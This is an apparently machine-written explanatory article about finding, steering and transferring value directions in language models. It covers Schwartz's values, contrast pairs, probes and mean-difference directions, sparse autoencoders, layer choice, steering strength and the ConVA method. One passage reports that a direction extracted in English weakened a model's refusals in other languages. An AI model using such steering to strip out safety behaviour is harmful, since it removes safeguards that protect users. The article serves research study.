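# Transferring values between language models: how value representations are found, steered and moved

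## What it means for a language model to hold a value, and for that value to be moved

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then usually train it further to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful requests. The model's answers favour some things over others, such as safety over novelty or truth over flattery. Since about 2023, researchers have been looking for the internal patterns behind such preferences. They try to strengthen or weaken these patterns while the model runs, and to carry them from one language to another or from one model to another. This approach is attractive in large part because adding a list of numbers to a model's internal state takes far less data and computing power than retraining it. If the same list worked in other models too, researchers would not have to repeat the search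 for each one.

### Activations and directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, several thousand long in a typical model, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the token's current list and those of earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the token's list. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*, and the running sum across layers is the *residual stream*. Because each layer adds to this sum rather than replacing it, later layers can still use what earlier ones contributed.

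A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and such a space has directions. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that many concepts a person would recognise correspond to directions in this space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a compact version. At a fixed layer, an activation h is a sum:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here b is an offset that does not depend on the text, each v is a direction of length one that stands for a concept, and each α is the amount of that concept present at this token. The directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a researcher can estimate how much of a concept is present by multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding up the products, which is called projection. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text about a cat, which produces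 an activation that lies far along the directions for furriness and pointed ears, so the activations for different cats are close together.

Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues with popularising it. They think a 2013 finding about word representations probably also helped make the idea prominent. It showed that subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". They list later studies that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also list failures. Models place the days of the week on a circle, and researchers found no linear representation of the relation between a company and its chief executive in the two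 models they examined. Models therefore don't represent every concept as a direction. They do represent some concepts this way, but that claim is too loose for any experiment to refute. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and set of test texts.

Researchers trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello, then fitted *probes*, simple classifiers that read from activations whether something is present. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. The model did represent the board, but the researchers had first described it in the wrong terms. Anyone looking for values could make the same mistake, because a model may not divide up moral matters where the English words "fairness" and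 "loyalty" do.

### What researchers count as a value

The most common starting point is Shalom Schwartz's theory from psychology. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance from person to person and guide people's lives. It distinguishes ten values by the motive behind each.

| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
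| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
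| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow a circle, so the last value, universalism, sits next to the first, self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one wedge. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, have similar motives and tend to go together. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, seeking novelty undermines old customs, and seeking one's own success gets in the way of helping others. Schwartz (2022) adds that people do pursue conflicting values, but not in a single act. Samples from 67 nations fit the circle, and when researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the list lacked, no eleventh value emerged. Work on language models often uses a finer division. *Steering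 Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses twenty categories, which split power, for example, into dominance over people and control of resources.

Other papers use the word "value" far more freely. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) studies seven "value concepts": commonsense morality, deontology (the ethics of duty), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. Few of these are values in Schwartz's sense. Deontology and utilitarianism are theories about what makes an act right. Xu and colleagues measure harmfulness as a property of requests, by pairing a harmless instruction with a harmful one. A model could tell the two apart perfectly without preferring either. Truthfulness is also easy to confuse with honesty. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one states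 what it believes, which may be wrong.

A value differs from both a single behaviour and a stated opinion. Refusing a request is a behaviour, and it could reflect conformity to a rule or concern for whoever might get hurt. A model's stated opinion about its values can be a poor guide to its choices. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini about "social power" in the setting of health in Nigeria, and it disagreed with that value. When offered two actions in the same setting, it picked the one that expressed social power. They scored the match between statements and choices from 0 to 1 across 132 combinations of country and topic, with 56 values in each. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56, the highest of the models tested, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18.

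A larger comparison supports this. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into multiple-choice questions in which each option served a different one of Schwartz's values. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered these questions and a standard 40-item values questionnaire. The models made almost identical choices, but each model's self-reported profile on the questionnaire correlated with the profile of its choices at only 0.32 on average. For 47 human participants the figure was 0.41. Each profile contains just ten numbers, so the difference between models and people is weak evidence, and the finding that both correlations are low is more reliable.

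A direction extracted from texts *about* a value may therefore capture a way of talking, or even just a topic. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for the value of security. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write texts that did and did not express security, the texts that did were full of words such as "online", "digital" and "financial". A direction fitted to those texts would have pointed partly toward computer security.

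### Reading, steering, and two harder claims

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the general approach in *Representation Engineering*. Others were already adding difference vectors to activations. Zou and colleagues combined that work with the older practice of probing and proposed studying directions in their own right, while much of the field was trying to explain models neuron by neuron. Their programme has two parts. In *reading*, a researcher shows the model texts that differ in some concept, records the activations and finds the direction that separates them. In *control*, which most later papers call *steering*, the researcher adds or subtracts that direction from the activations while the model runs. When the concept is a value, the direction is called a *value direction*, value vector, concept vector or steering vector.

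Zou and colleagues tested how well a model's activations, read without changing them, could identify correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The standard scoring method takes the answer to which a model assigns the highest probability. By that method, three Llama 2 chat models from Meta chose correctly 32% of the time on average. When Zou and colleagues instead picked the answer whose activation lay furthest along a truthfulness direction, the average rose to about 60%. They conclude that the models often knew the right answer and gave another. That may be too strong, because asking the models to rate each answer's truthfulness already raised the average to 47%, so part of the gap comes from the scoring. Even so, the activations contained information that the ordinary output did not reflect.

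To say that a value has moved from a *source* (the language or model a direction comes from) to a *target* (the one that receives it) is to say more than this. Take fairness. There are four things a researcher might claim, each bolder than the one before:

- A probe can read fairness from the model's activations.
- Adding a fairness direction makes the model's output fairer.
- Source and target represent fairness alike.
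- A direction extracted in the source changes the target as the target's own would.

Papers slide between these easily, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

Being able to read a value from a model's activations does not guarantee being able to steer it, because a model can compute something and then not use it. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation (text goes in, and a readable pattern appears) from its use (later layers act on the pattern). A probe tests only formation. There is also a geometric reason. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a concept from the vector that best reads it. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. A probe that detects cats and ignores happiness must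 be perpendicular to "happy". The vector (1, −0.75) is a perfect detector, since its dot product with "cat" is 1 and with "happy" is 0. But adding it to an activation adds 1.56 units of "cat" and removes 0.94 units of "happy". If neighbouring values such as benevolence and universalism overlap in the same way, steering with a good probe for one would weaken the other.

Successful steering does not establish that a model represents the value, let alone that two models represent it alike. Abootorabi and colleagues compared directions computed by averaging activations with vectors that an optimiser had tuned to produce the desired answers. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the best of the tuned vectors raised the share of value-aligned answers by 9.6 percentage points, and the best of the averaged directions raised it by 11.7. The averaged directions showed traces of Schwartz's circle, but the tuned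 vectors showed almost none. A vector can evidently push a model toward the desired answers through a shortcut, and that shortcut may differ between models.

"Alike" also needs a definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. On the strictest reading, source and target share the same direction. A looser reading allows the source's space to be rotated first, and a still looser one allows any linear conversion. Looser standards are easier to meet but less informative. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. The theorem does not cover the cases of most interest, such as two models from different companies,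 because their output distributions differ.

A carried direction can fail even when the representations match, because the match concerns how text becomes activations, while the effect depends on what later layers do with them. For example, the target might encode fairness just as the source does but hardly use it when producing an answer. It is therefore useful to compare the carried direction with a *native direction*, one extracted in the target itself. If the native direction has no effect either, the target is hard to steer toward that value and the transfer did not cause the failure.

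The ladder is not strict, though, because a direction can carry over without a close match. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Xu and colleagues found that the English directions for their seven concepts differed noticeably from those of other languages, which were more similar to one another. A direction from English still weakened the model's refusals in other languages nearly as well as each language's own direction did. Similarity between two directions is therefore at best weak evidence that one can replace the other.

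### Four distances

Researchers have tried to move values over four distances, the shortest being between languages within one model. The model uses the same layers for every language, so a researcher can compute a direction from its activations on English text and add it unchanged while the model writes Swahili.

The next distance is between versions of one model, such as the model before and after its developer trained it to chat. The two have activations of the same length and a common origin, so copying is still possible. *Beyond the Black Box* gives some reason to expect it to work, as it describes probing experiments in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in a model's initial training, before any chat training. But Abootorabi and colleagues found Schwartz's circle fainter in the chat-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B than in the original, which is a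 reason for caution.

Copying a direction between unrelated models makes no sense. One model's activations may have 4,096 entries and another's 5,120, and even when the lengths match, the seventeenth entry in one doesn't correspond to the seventeenth in the other. The researcher has to fit an *activation map*, a function that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's on the same texts, and apply it to the direction.

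The last route is training data, which doesn't require extracting a direction. A developer trains the target on text the source wrote, and the question is whether the target then has the source's values, even if the text never mentioned them.

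## Extracting a direction for a value

Three of these four routes need a value direction, and researchers extract it in much the same way for all three. They write *contrast pairs*, pairs of texts that differ in the value and as little as possible in anything else. They run the texts through the model, record the activations and compute a direction at each layer. Finally, they use held-out texts to choose which layers to steer.

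### Writing contrast pairs

It is difficult to write contrasting texts that differ only in the value. Jin and colleagues, who developed Controlled Value Vector Activation (ConVA), found that their first texts about security fell well short of this. GPT-4o had written 100 sentences that embody security and 100 that resist it. When they listed the 25 most frequent words on each side, ignoring very common ones such as "the", only 3 words were on both lists. The words only on the security list included "digital" and "financial", the kind of word that shifts a direction toward computer security, while those only on the opposing list included "social" and "individual".

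To remedy this, they derived each negative text from a positive one. GPT-4o wrote 25 positive texts for each of four prompts, which asked for statements or questions in the first or third person. It then rewrote each text so that the character did the opposite, keeping the setting and sentence structure the same as far as possible. The new version had to justify the character's behaviour without hinting that it was wrong. In the resulting 100 pairs, the number of words found on only one list fell from 22 to 8. Those 8 included words about the value itself, such as "safe" and "secure" on one list and "unpredictability" on the other. "Financial" was now on both lists. Directions from the matched pairs also steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model more successfully than directions from the careless ones.

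Jin and colleagues checked the pairs by having three people read 200 of the texts, 20 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The readers judged 98%, 99% and 95% of them suitable. However, they judged only whether each text expressed the value or its opposite, not whether the two halves of a pair matched in other respects.

Another check was to decode each direction into words by finding the tokens it makes more likely when the model turns its activations into output. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the direction for achievement decoded to "perseverance" and "persistence", hedonism to "indulge" and "treats", and conformity to "compliance" and "loyalty". Security gave "security", "diligence" and "awareness", but also "installing", so the matching may not have fully removed the computing sense of the word. Power gave "politician" along with "ApiController", a programming term. These words come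 from layer 31, one of the final layers that ConVA does not steer, so they are only indirect evidence about the directions used for steering.

A hundred pairs were enough for every value Jin and colleagues tried, but some values needed more data than others. When they used only 80% of the pairs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering toward hedonism and stimulation worked as well as before, but the success rate for achievement and power fell by about 13% to 40%.

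Researchers must also choose what the negative text contains. In ConVA it opposes the value. Abootorabi and colleagues instead paired each answer that expressed a value with a neutral one, in a collection of about 26,000 items. If the value is benevolence and the positive text has someone lending money to a neighbour, an opposing text might have them refuse, while a neutral one might have them discuss the weather. The first pairing gives a direction from hostility to benevolence and the second gives one from indifference to benevolence, and these may not coincide. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended ConVA's method to 31 values, including karma, honour and the southern African ethic of ubuntu. They prompted for a negative text that avoids or opposes the value, which allows both kinds.

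Other researchers start from a decision. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs one situation with two opposite options, without mentioning any country. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses scenarios in which values conflict, and contrasts a response that strongly expresses the value with one that does not. Such pairs keep the topic constant and resemble the choices a steered model will face. But if the alternative to security is usually stimulation, the direction extracted for security will partly point away from stimulation.

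### Recording the activations

The researcher runs each text through the model and saves the residual stream at every layer, usually at the last token, because an activation reflects only its own token and those before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both sentences, even though the word has different meanings. Similarly, if a sentence ends with a character's choice, earlier activations contain nothing about that choice. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the last token with the highest score over all tokens, and found that the last token separated true from false answers and good from bad reviews more reliably in all three models tested.

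In one common format, both texts contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the last token, the answer letter. If "A" always marks the answer that expresses the value, the direction will partly encode the letter A, so the researcher has to vary which letter marks that answer.

### Averages, classifiers and principal components

The simplest direction is the *mean difference*. With h⁺ for the activation on a positive text and h⁻ for the activation on its negative partner, it is

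v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

for n pairs. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses this recipe for personality traits. It takes 200 pairs matched for length, topic and syntax, averages the differences at each layer and scales the result to length one. For the low end of a trait it reverses the sign, which assumes that the two ends lie on one line. Shuffling the partners would not change the average at all. Matching is still worthwhile, because whatever the two sides have in common cancels out.

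The method needs no training and has no settings to adjust. Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the mean of the differences is the best single vector to add to every negative activation if the goal is to minimize the average squared distance to the positive partners. This is true for the same reason that the average of a set of numbers is the number closest to them all in squared distance. The result is only about activations, so it doesn't establish that this vector will change the model's answers the most.

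The mean difference also extends to values that come in degrees. In *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a judge scores how far each response favours one value over another, and a regression finds the direction in which activations change with the score among responses to the same request. If the only scores were 0 and 1, a simple regression would give the mean difference. Switching from steering one way along this direction to steering equally strongly the other way changed the judge's scores by an average of 59 points across eight pairs of values, compared with 3 points for random directions.

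ConVA uses a *linear classifier*, which computes the probability that a text expresses the value as sigmoid(w·h + b), where the sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and w, scaled to length one, becomes the value direction. The classifier's advantage is that it also provides an accuracy, which helps in choosing layers, and a probability, which ConVA uses to set the steering strength.

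*Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, offers two versions. One analyses activations measured from the midpoint of their pair, and the other analyses the differences within pairs. These can give quite different results. Suppose all pairs differ by exactly the same vector. The first version recovers its direction, because the activations lie at plus and minus half that vector from their midpoints. A standard analysis of the differences first subtracts their mean, which here leaves nothing to analyse. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so *EasySteer* flips the direction if the negative texts score higher on it.

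This approach is attractive because it needs almost no labels. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that pairs texts at random and looks for the main axis of their differences. But the approach only works if the value is the largest difference between the texts. When Im and Li plotted activations for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the difference between the positive and negative texts was almost at right angles to the principal component.

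Im and Li compared the methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using seven behaviours that included corrigibility and wealth-seeking. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference did best for all seven. For corrigibility, it raised the average probability of the intended answer to 86%, compared with 79% for the classifier and 64% for the principal component of the differences. On free-form answers, the mean difference did best for four behaviours and the classifier for three, sometimes by a large margin. Scores for steering toward and away from corrigibility differed by 7.6 points on a ten-point scale with the classifier and by 2.3 with the mean difference.

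Differences in steering strength make it hard to know how much of this is due to the directions themselves. Im and Li followed earlier practice in setting the length of the classifier's vector, which made it much shorter than the mean difference, and they never multiplied the classifier's vector by more than three. Some of the mean difference's lead on multiple-choice questions may therefore come from stronger steering. Zheng and colleagues tried all three methods on identical pairs and got the opposite ranking on fluency. Steering produced gibberish 0.7% of the time with the classifier, 6.8% with the principal component and 11.9% with the mean difference. However, they adjusted the classifier's strength to each input and kept the other two fixed.

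### Why the best detector may not steer best

When Sadeghi and Becker held the disruption to unrelated text constant, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment in three models was not the one that best steered the models toward it.

In a simplified example, activations have only two entries, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. On average, texts that express security lie 2 units further along the horizontal axis and 1 unit further along the vertical axis than texts that oppose it, so the mean difference is (2, 1). Within each group, the variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated.

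To tell the groups apart, we want a direction along which their averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The best choice is the *linear discriminant*, which is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within the groups. Because the coordinates here are uncorrelated, we can divide each entry of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1). The discriminant gives less weight to the horizontal coordinate because individual texts vary more along it.

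| | Mean difference (2, 1) | Discriminant (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the group averages along the direction | 2.24 | 1.79 |
| Standard deviation within a group along the direction | 1.84 | 1.26 |
| Distance divided by standard deviation | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| Texts sorted correctly, if both groups are equally large and bell-shaped | 73% | 76% |
| Closest that steering can bring the opposing average to the security average | 0 | 1.34 |

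The discriminant is the better detector, but steering requires moving activations from one group toward the other. Adding (2, 1) to the average opposing activation takes it exactly to the average security activation. The closest multiple of the discriminant, (0.5, 1), is (0.8, 1.6), which moves the activation too little horizontally and too far vertically. Horizontal variation makes it harder to tell which group a text belongs to, but it is no reason to move the text's activation less horizontally.

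If the variance were equal in every direction, the discriminant and the mean difference would point the same way, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which they stay close. They can also differ a lot. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes activations that overlap heavily along the mean difference, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

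The mean difference is not always the best steering direction, because a direction's effect depends on what later layers do with the activation. If they respond only to the horizontal coordinate, a step of length one along the mean difference moves that coordinate by 0.89, compared with 0.45 for the same step along the discriminant. If they respond only to the vertical coordinate, the figures are reversed. The argument for the mean difference is that the model's activations already change in this direction when a text expresses the value, so later layers have probably learned to respond to it.

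### Probes that read well and do nothing

Dividing by the variance can give a very misleading direction when some variances are tiny. Suppose the example had a third coordinate, which the model doesn't use, with a variance of 0.0001. With 100 texts on each side, the averages for that coordinate could easily differ by 0.001 through chance. Dividing 0.001 by the variance gives 10, so the discriminant becomes (0.5, 1, 10), and steering with it mostly changes the unused coordinate.

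The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which penalises large weights. In this example, it amounts to adding a constant to each variance before dividing. With a constant of 1, the direction becomes roughly (0.4, 0.5, 0.001), so the useless coordinate is almost zero. As the constant grows, the direction moves closer to that of the mean difference.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found this failure in a real model. They used 8,000 prompts to fit probes that predicted people's birth years from the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. To test a probe's direction, they replaced the part of the model's activation for one person that lay along that direction with the same part for another person. If the model uses that direction, its guess at the first person's decade of birth should move toward the second person's.

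The unregularised probe had the lowest prediction error on the texts used to fit it, 0.07 against 0.25 for a regularised one. But swapping along its direction left the squared error between the model's predicted decade and the intended one at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the regularised probe's direction reduced that error to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the results of such swaps reduced it to 6.4. The regularised probe's direction was within about 26 degrees of this trained direction, while the unregularised probe's was almost at right angles to it.

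Testing on new data doesn't always expose the problem. It did in Llama 2, where the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people it had not seen. But in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the unregularised probe was still about ten times as accurate as the regularised one on new sequences, yet steering with it had virtually no effect. Too much regularisation also made the interventions worse. Emneby and colleagues chose the amount based on the interventions' effects, and recommend that others do the same.

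Their theory covers probes that predict a quantity, such as a year, whereas most value probes sort texts into two classes. It therefore suggests that ConVA's classifier could fail, but does not show that it does. A classifier may also do better in practice, because Im and Li show that when its weights start at zero, the first training step moves them in nearly the same direction as the mean difference. If training stops early, the weights may still point close to that direction.

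### Sparse autoencoders and optimised vectors

A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions without any contrast pairs. It is a small network that takes in an activation and scores it on far more features than the activation has entries. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the number of active features, so only a few are active on any given token. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to a single recognisable concept.

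With an autoencoder, a researcher can discover concepts that nobody thought to write pairs for. But because nobody specifies which concepts it learns, it may not have a feature for benevolence. Even if it does, someone has to find that feature among many thousands.

Wu and colleagues tested these features on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with sets of 500 concepts. The features did worse than the mean difference at both detecting concepts and steering toward them. Prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, steered best. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this test underestimated the autoencoders, because the results depend heavily on picking the right feature. They matched features to the topic tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange put on their posts, kept those that had a noticeable effect on the model's output and tuned the strength for each one. Steering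 then worked nearly as well as a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but not as well as prompting.

Most of this evidence concerns topics, such as baseball or the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues didn't match the contexts of their positive and negative texts, which matters less when the concept is itself a topic. The evidence on values is somewhat more favourable to autoencoders. Abootorabi and colleagues tested a method that applies contrast pairs to autoencoder features. In Qwen3.5-9B before chat training, the similarities between this method's directions correlated at 0.51 with the similarities that Schwartz's circle predicts, slightly above the 0.46 for the mean difference.

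The remaining option is to optimise a vector on the model's outputs. In the version Wu and colleagues describe, the researcher adds a vector to the activation at every token and adjusts the vector to make the model assign higher probability to texts that express the concept. This method targets behaviour directly and doesn't need the model's activations to differ neatly between two groups of texts. But it takes more computation and can result in shortcuts. In Abootorabi and colleagues' comparison, none of the three optimised methods had a correlation with the circle above 0.12, while the model's raw activations had a correlation of 0.22. Wu and colleagues also trained a single vector for both detection and steering, which was their only direction-based method that could compete with fine-tuning and prompting.

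### Choosing the layers

Any method can give a different direction at each layer, and some layers are much more useful than others. Researchers can't identify the useful layers from a classifier's accuracy on its own training texts. ConVA has 200 texts for each value, and an activation in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 entries. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 200 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

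ConVA measures accuracy on held-out texts and keeps the layers where it exceeds 0.9. Both texts in a pair should go into the training set or both into the test set, as otherwise the test texts will be near copies of the training texts. ConVA also leaves out the last five layers, because steering there tended to make the writing less fluent. Jin and colleagues suspect that these layers mostly arrange words and no longer process the value. Zheng and colleagues use layers 10 to 25 for all 31 values, which avoids a search for the best layers but ignores any differences between values.

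Held-out accuracy still measures detection, so it has the weakness described above. Im and Li measured the steering effect at each layer and found that it rose toward the middle of the model and then declined. Directions extracted from the residual stream tended to work better than those from three other places inside a layer. Emneby and colleagues also chose their layer by measuring the effect of intervening there. Choosing a layer this way is slower and requires a further set of texts for the final test, because the best of 32 layers will look better than it is on the texts used to pick it.

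## Steering a model toward a value

Once a researcher has a direction v for each chosen layer, steering is a small change to the model's computation. Each time the model produces an activation h at one of those layers, the software replaces it with

h′ = h + s·v

Here s is the *steering strength*. A positive s pushes the model toward the value and a negative s pushes it away. In the simplest version, s and v are the same for every token and every prompt. The model's weights don't change, so setting s to zero restores the original model.

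### What happens as the strength grows

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed how s affects the next token in a simplified model that converts activations directly into a score for each token. Adding s·v raises a token's score by s·m, where m is a fixed number for each token and is larger for tokens that fit the value. The model then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Increasing s therefore makes a token more likely only while its m is above the average m of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Increasing s also raises that average, so most tokens become more likely at first and then less likely.

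Take a model that can choose only between "the" (m = 0), "careful" (m = 1) and "safe" (m = 2), while we steer it toward security:

| Strength | "the" | "careful" | "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

At moderate strength, both words that fit the value become more common. At strength 5, the model writes "safe" almost every time, even where the grammar requires "the".

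Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens that belong to it. This suggests a useful middle range, in which the value's words are already likely and the output has not yet collapsed onto a few of them. The location of the peaks depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every prompt. Their model treats a concept as a set of tokens, which is crude for a value like benevolence, but they found the predicted patterns in eleven real language models. Real transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before using it, so if s is very large, s·v makes up almost all of the rescaled activation and the prompt hardly matters.

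Experiments show the same trade-off. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model toward personality traits and features of language. Stronger steering generally made the answers express the target more, but beyond a certain strength the model followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. The damage can start with a misspelled word. When Jin and colleagues steered Llama 2 toward tradition with fixed-strength addition, it recommended celebrating "traditional holays". Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work with more serious damage, in which strong steering sometimes reduced performance about as much as halving the computing power used for the model's initial training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes the same problem for honesty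 and compassion in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

A steering strength that works in one place may be far too high in another, because its effect depends on the size of the activations. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its steering of a 2-billion-parameter model by the typical length of an activation at each layer, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same settings therefore pushed 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the output became incoherent.

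Researchers usually set the steering strength by trial and error. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then searched around the best one in steps of 0.1. They kept the setting that expressed the trait most while another model still rated the text's coherence at 75 or more out of 100. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) sets a target level of coherence and uses binary search to find the strength that produces it. This makes comparisons between methods fairer because every method is tested at the same level of coherence.

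The steering strength can also vary while the model writes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes several rules for this. One steers only the first few tokens, and others reduce the strength gradually. A third kind steers harder when a probe detects less of the concept in the current activation.

### ConVA's smallest sufficient push

In ConVA, Jin and colleagues also use a probe, but calculate exactly how large the push must be. At each layer, their linear classifier gives the value a probability of sigmoid(w·h + b), and v is w divided by its length, ‖w‖. ConVA looks for the smallest push ε that raises this probability to a target P₀. After the push, the number inside the sigmoid is w·(h + εv) + b. Since w·v = ‖w‖, this equals w·h + b + ε‖w‖. It has to reach the number whose sigmoid is P₀, which is ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)). Solving for ε gives

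ε = [ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w·h − b] / ‖w‖

If the probability is already at least P₀, ConVA leaves the activation alone.

Suppose that w = (3, 4), b = −1 and the activation h is (0.2, 0.1). Then w·h + b = 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, so the classifier starts at a probability of 0.5. To reach a target of 0.9, the sigmoid's input must rise to ln 9, or about 2.197. The length of w is 5, so the push is 2.197/5, or about 0.44. It acts along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which shifts the activation by about (0.26, 0.35) to about (0.46, 0.45). An activation of (1, 1) would get no push, because the classifier already gives it a probability above 0.99. An activation of (−0.4, −0.3) would need a push of about 1.12, whereas fixed-strength addition would push all three activations by the same amount.

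Pushing the activation along w reaches the target with the smallest change, because w is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. But the push won't change the model's answer if later layers don't use the same information as the classifier.

The second part of ConVA is a gate. A separate classifier, built to detect human values in arguments, scores the prompt, and ConVA steers only if the score is high enough. Jin and colleagues tested this on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Llama 2 answered 47.6% of the questions correctly without steering, 45.5% with ConVA and 27.2% with ConVA's gate removed. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options, so even the smallest sufficient push removed nearly all of the model's ability on these questions. The gate prevented most of this damage by turning steering off, but it can't help when a prompt involves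 a value and also requires knowledge or careful reasoning.

ConVA still needs tuning for each value. For Llama 2, Jin and colleagues used target probabilities from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security, and gate thresholds from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement.

### How well ConVA works

Jin and colleagues wrote 100 questions for each of Schwartz's ten values with GPT-4o's help. Each question describes a choice, such as whether someone should spend a bonus on a luxurious holiday or save it for a child's education. GPT-4o then judged whether the model's answer put the value first. On Llama 2, ConVA's success rate was on average 29.6% higher, in relative terms, than the alternatives', and for every value at least 97% of its answers were fluent. ConVA and the other methods were all least successful with power.

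Three people also judged 100 answers from each of three methods. The table gives the range of their results.

| Method | Answers that put the value first | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Fixed-strength addition | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

The majority of the three agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of the judgements about values, so the automatic scores are probably sound.

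The comparison with prompting is less convincing. The prompt described the model as having "a high level of hedonism", defined hedonism and included the question, but it had no instruction to pick the option that best served hedonism. Llama 2 tends to answer such questions with a list of pros and cons, without prioritizing any value. In the published example about tradition, the prompted model recommended a balance between old and new celebrations, while the model steered with ConVA favored tradition. Some of ConVA's lead may come from making the model take a side, and a more direct prompt might have done the same.

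Fine-tuning had an average success rate 70.3% lower than ConVA's in relative terms. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for ten rounds on an existing dataset built on Schwartz's theory, training only a small set of added weights. This took up to ten hours per value, while finding a ConVA direction took less than 20 minutes on a weaker graphics card. They tried only this one setup, so the result is weak evidence of how well fine-tuning could work with training data closer to the test questions.

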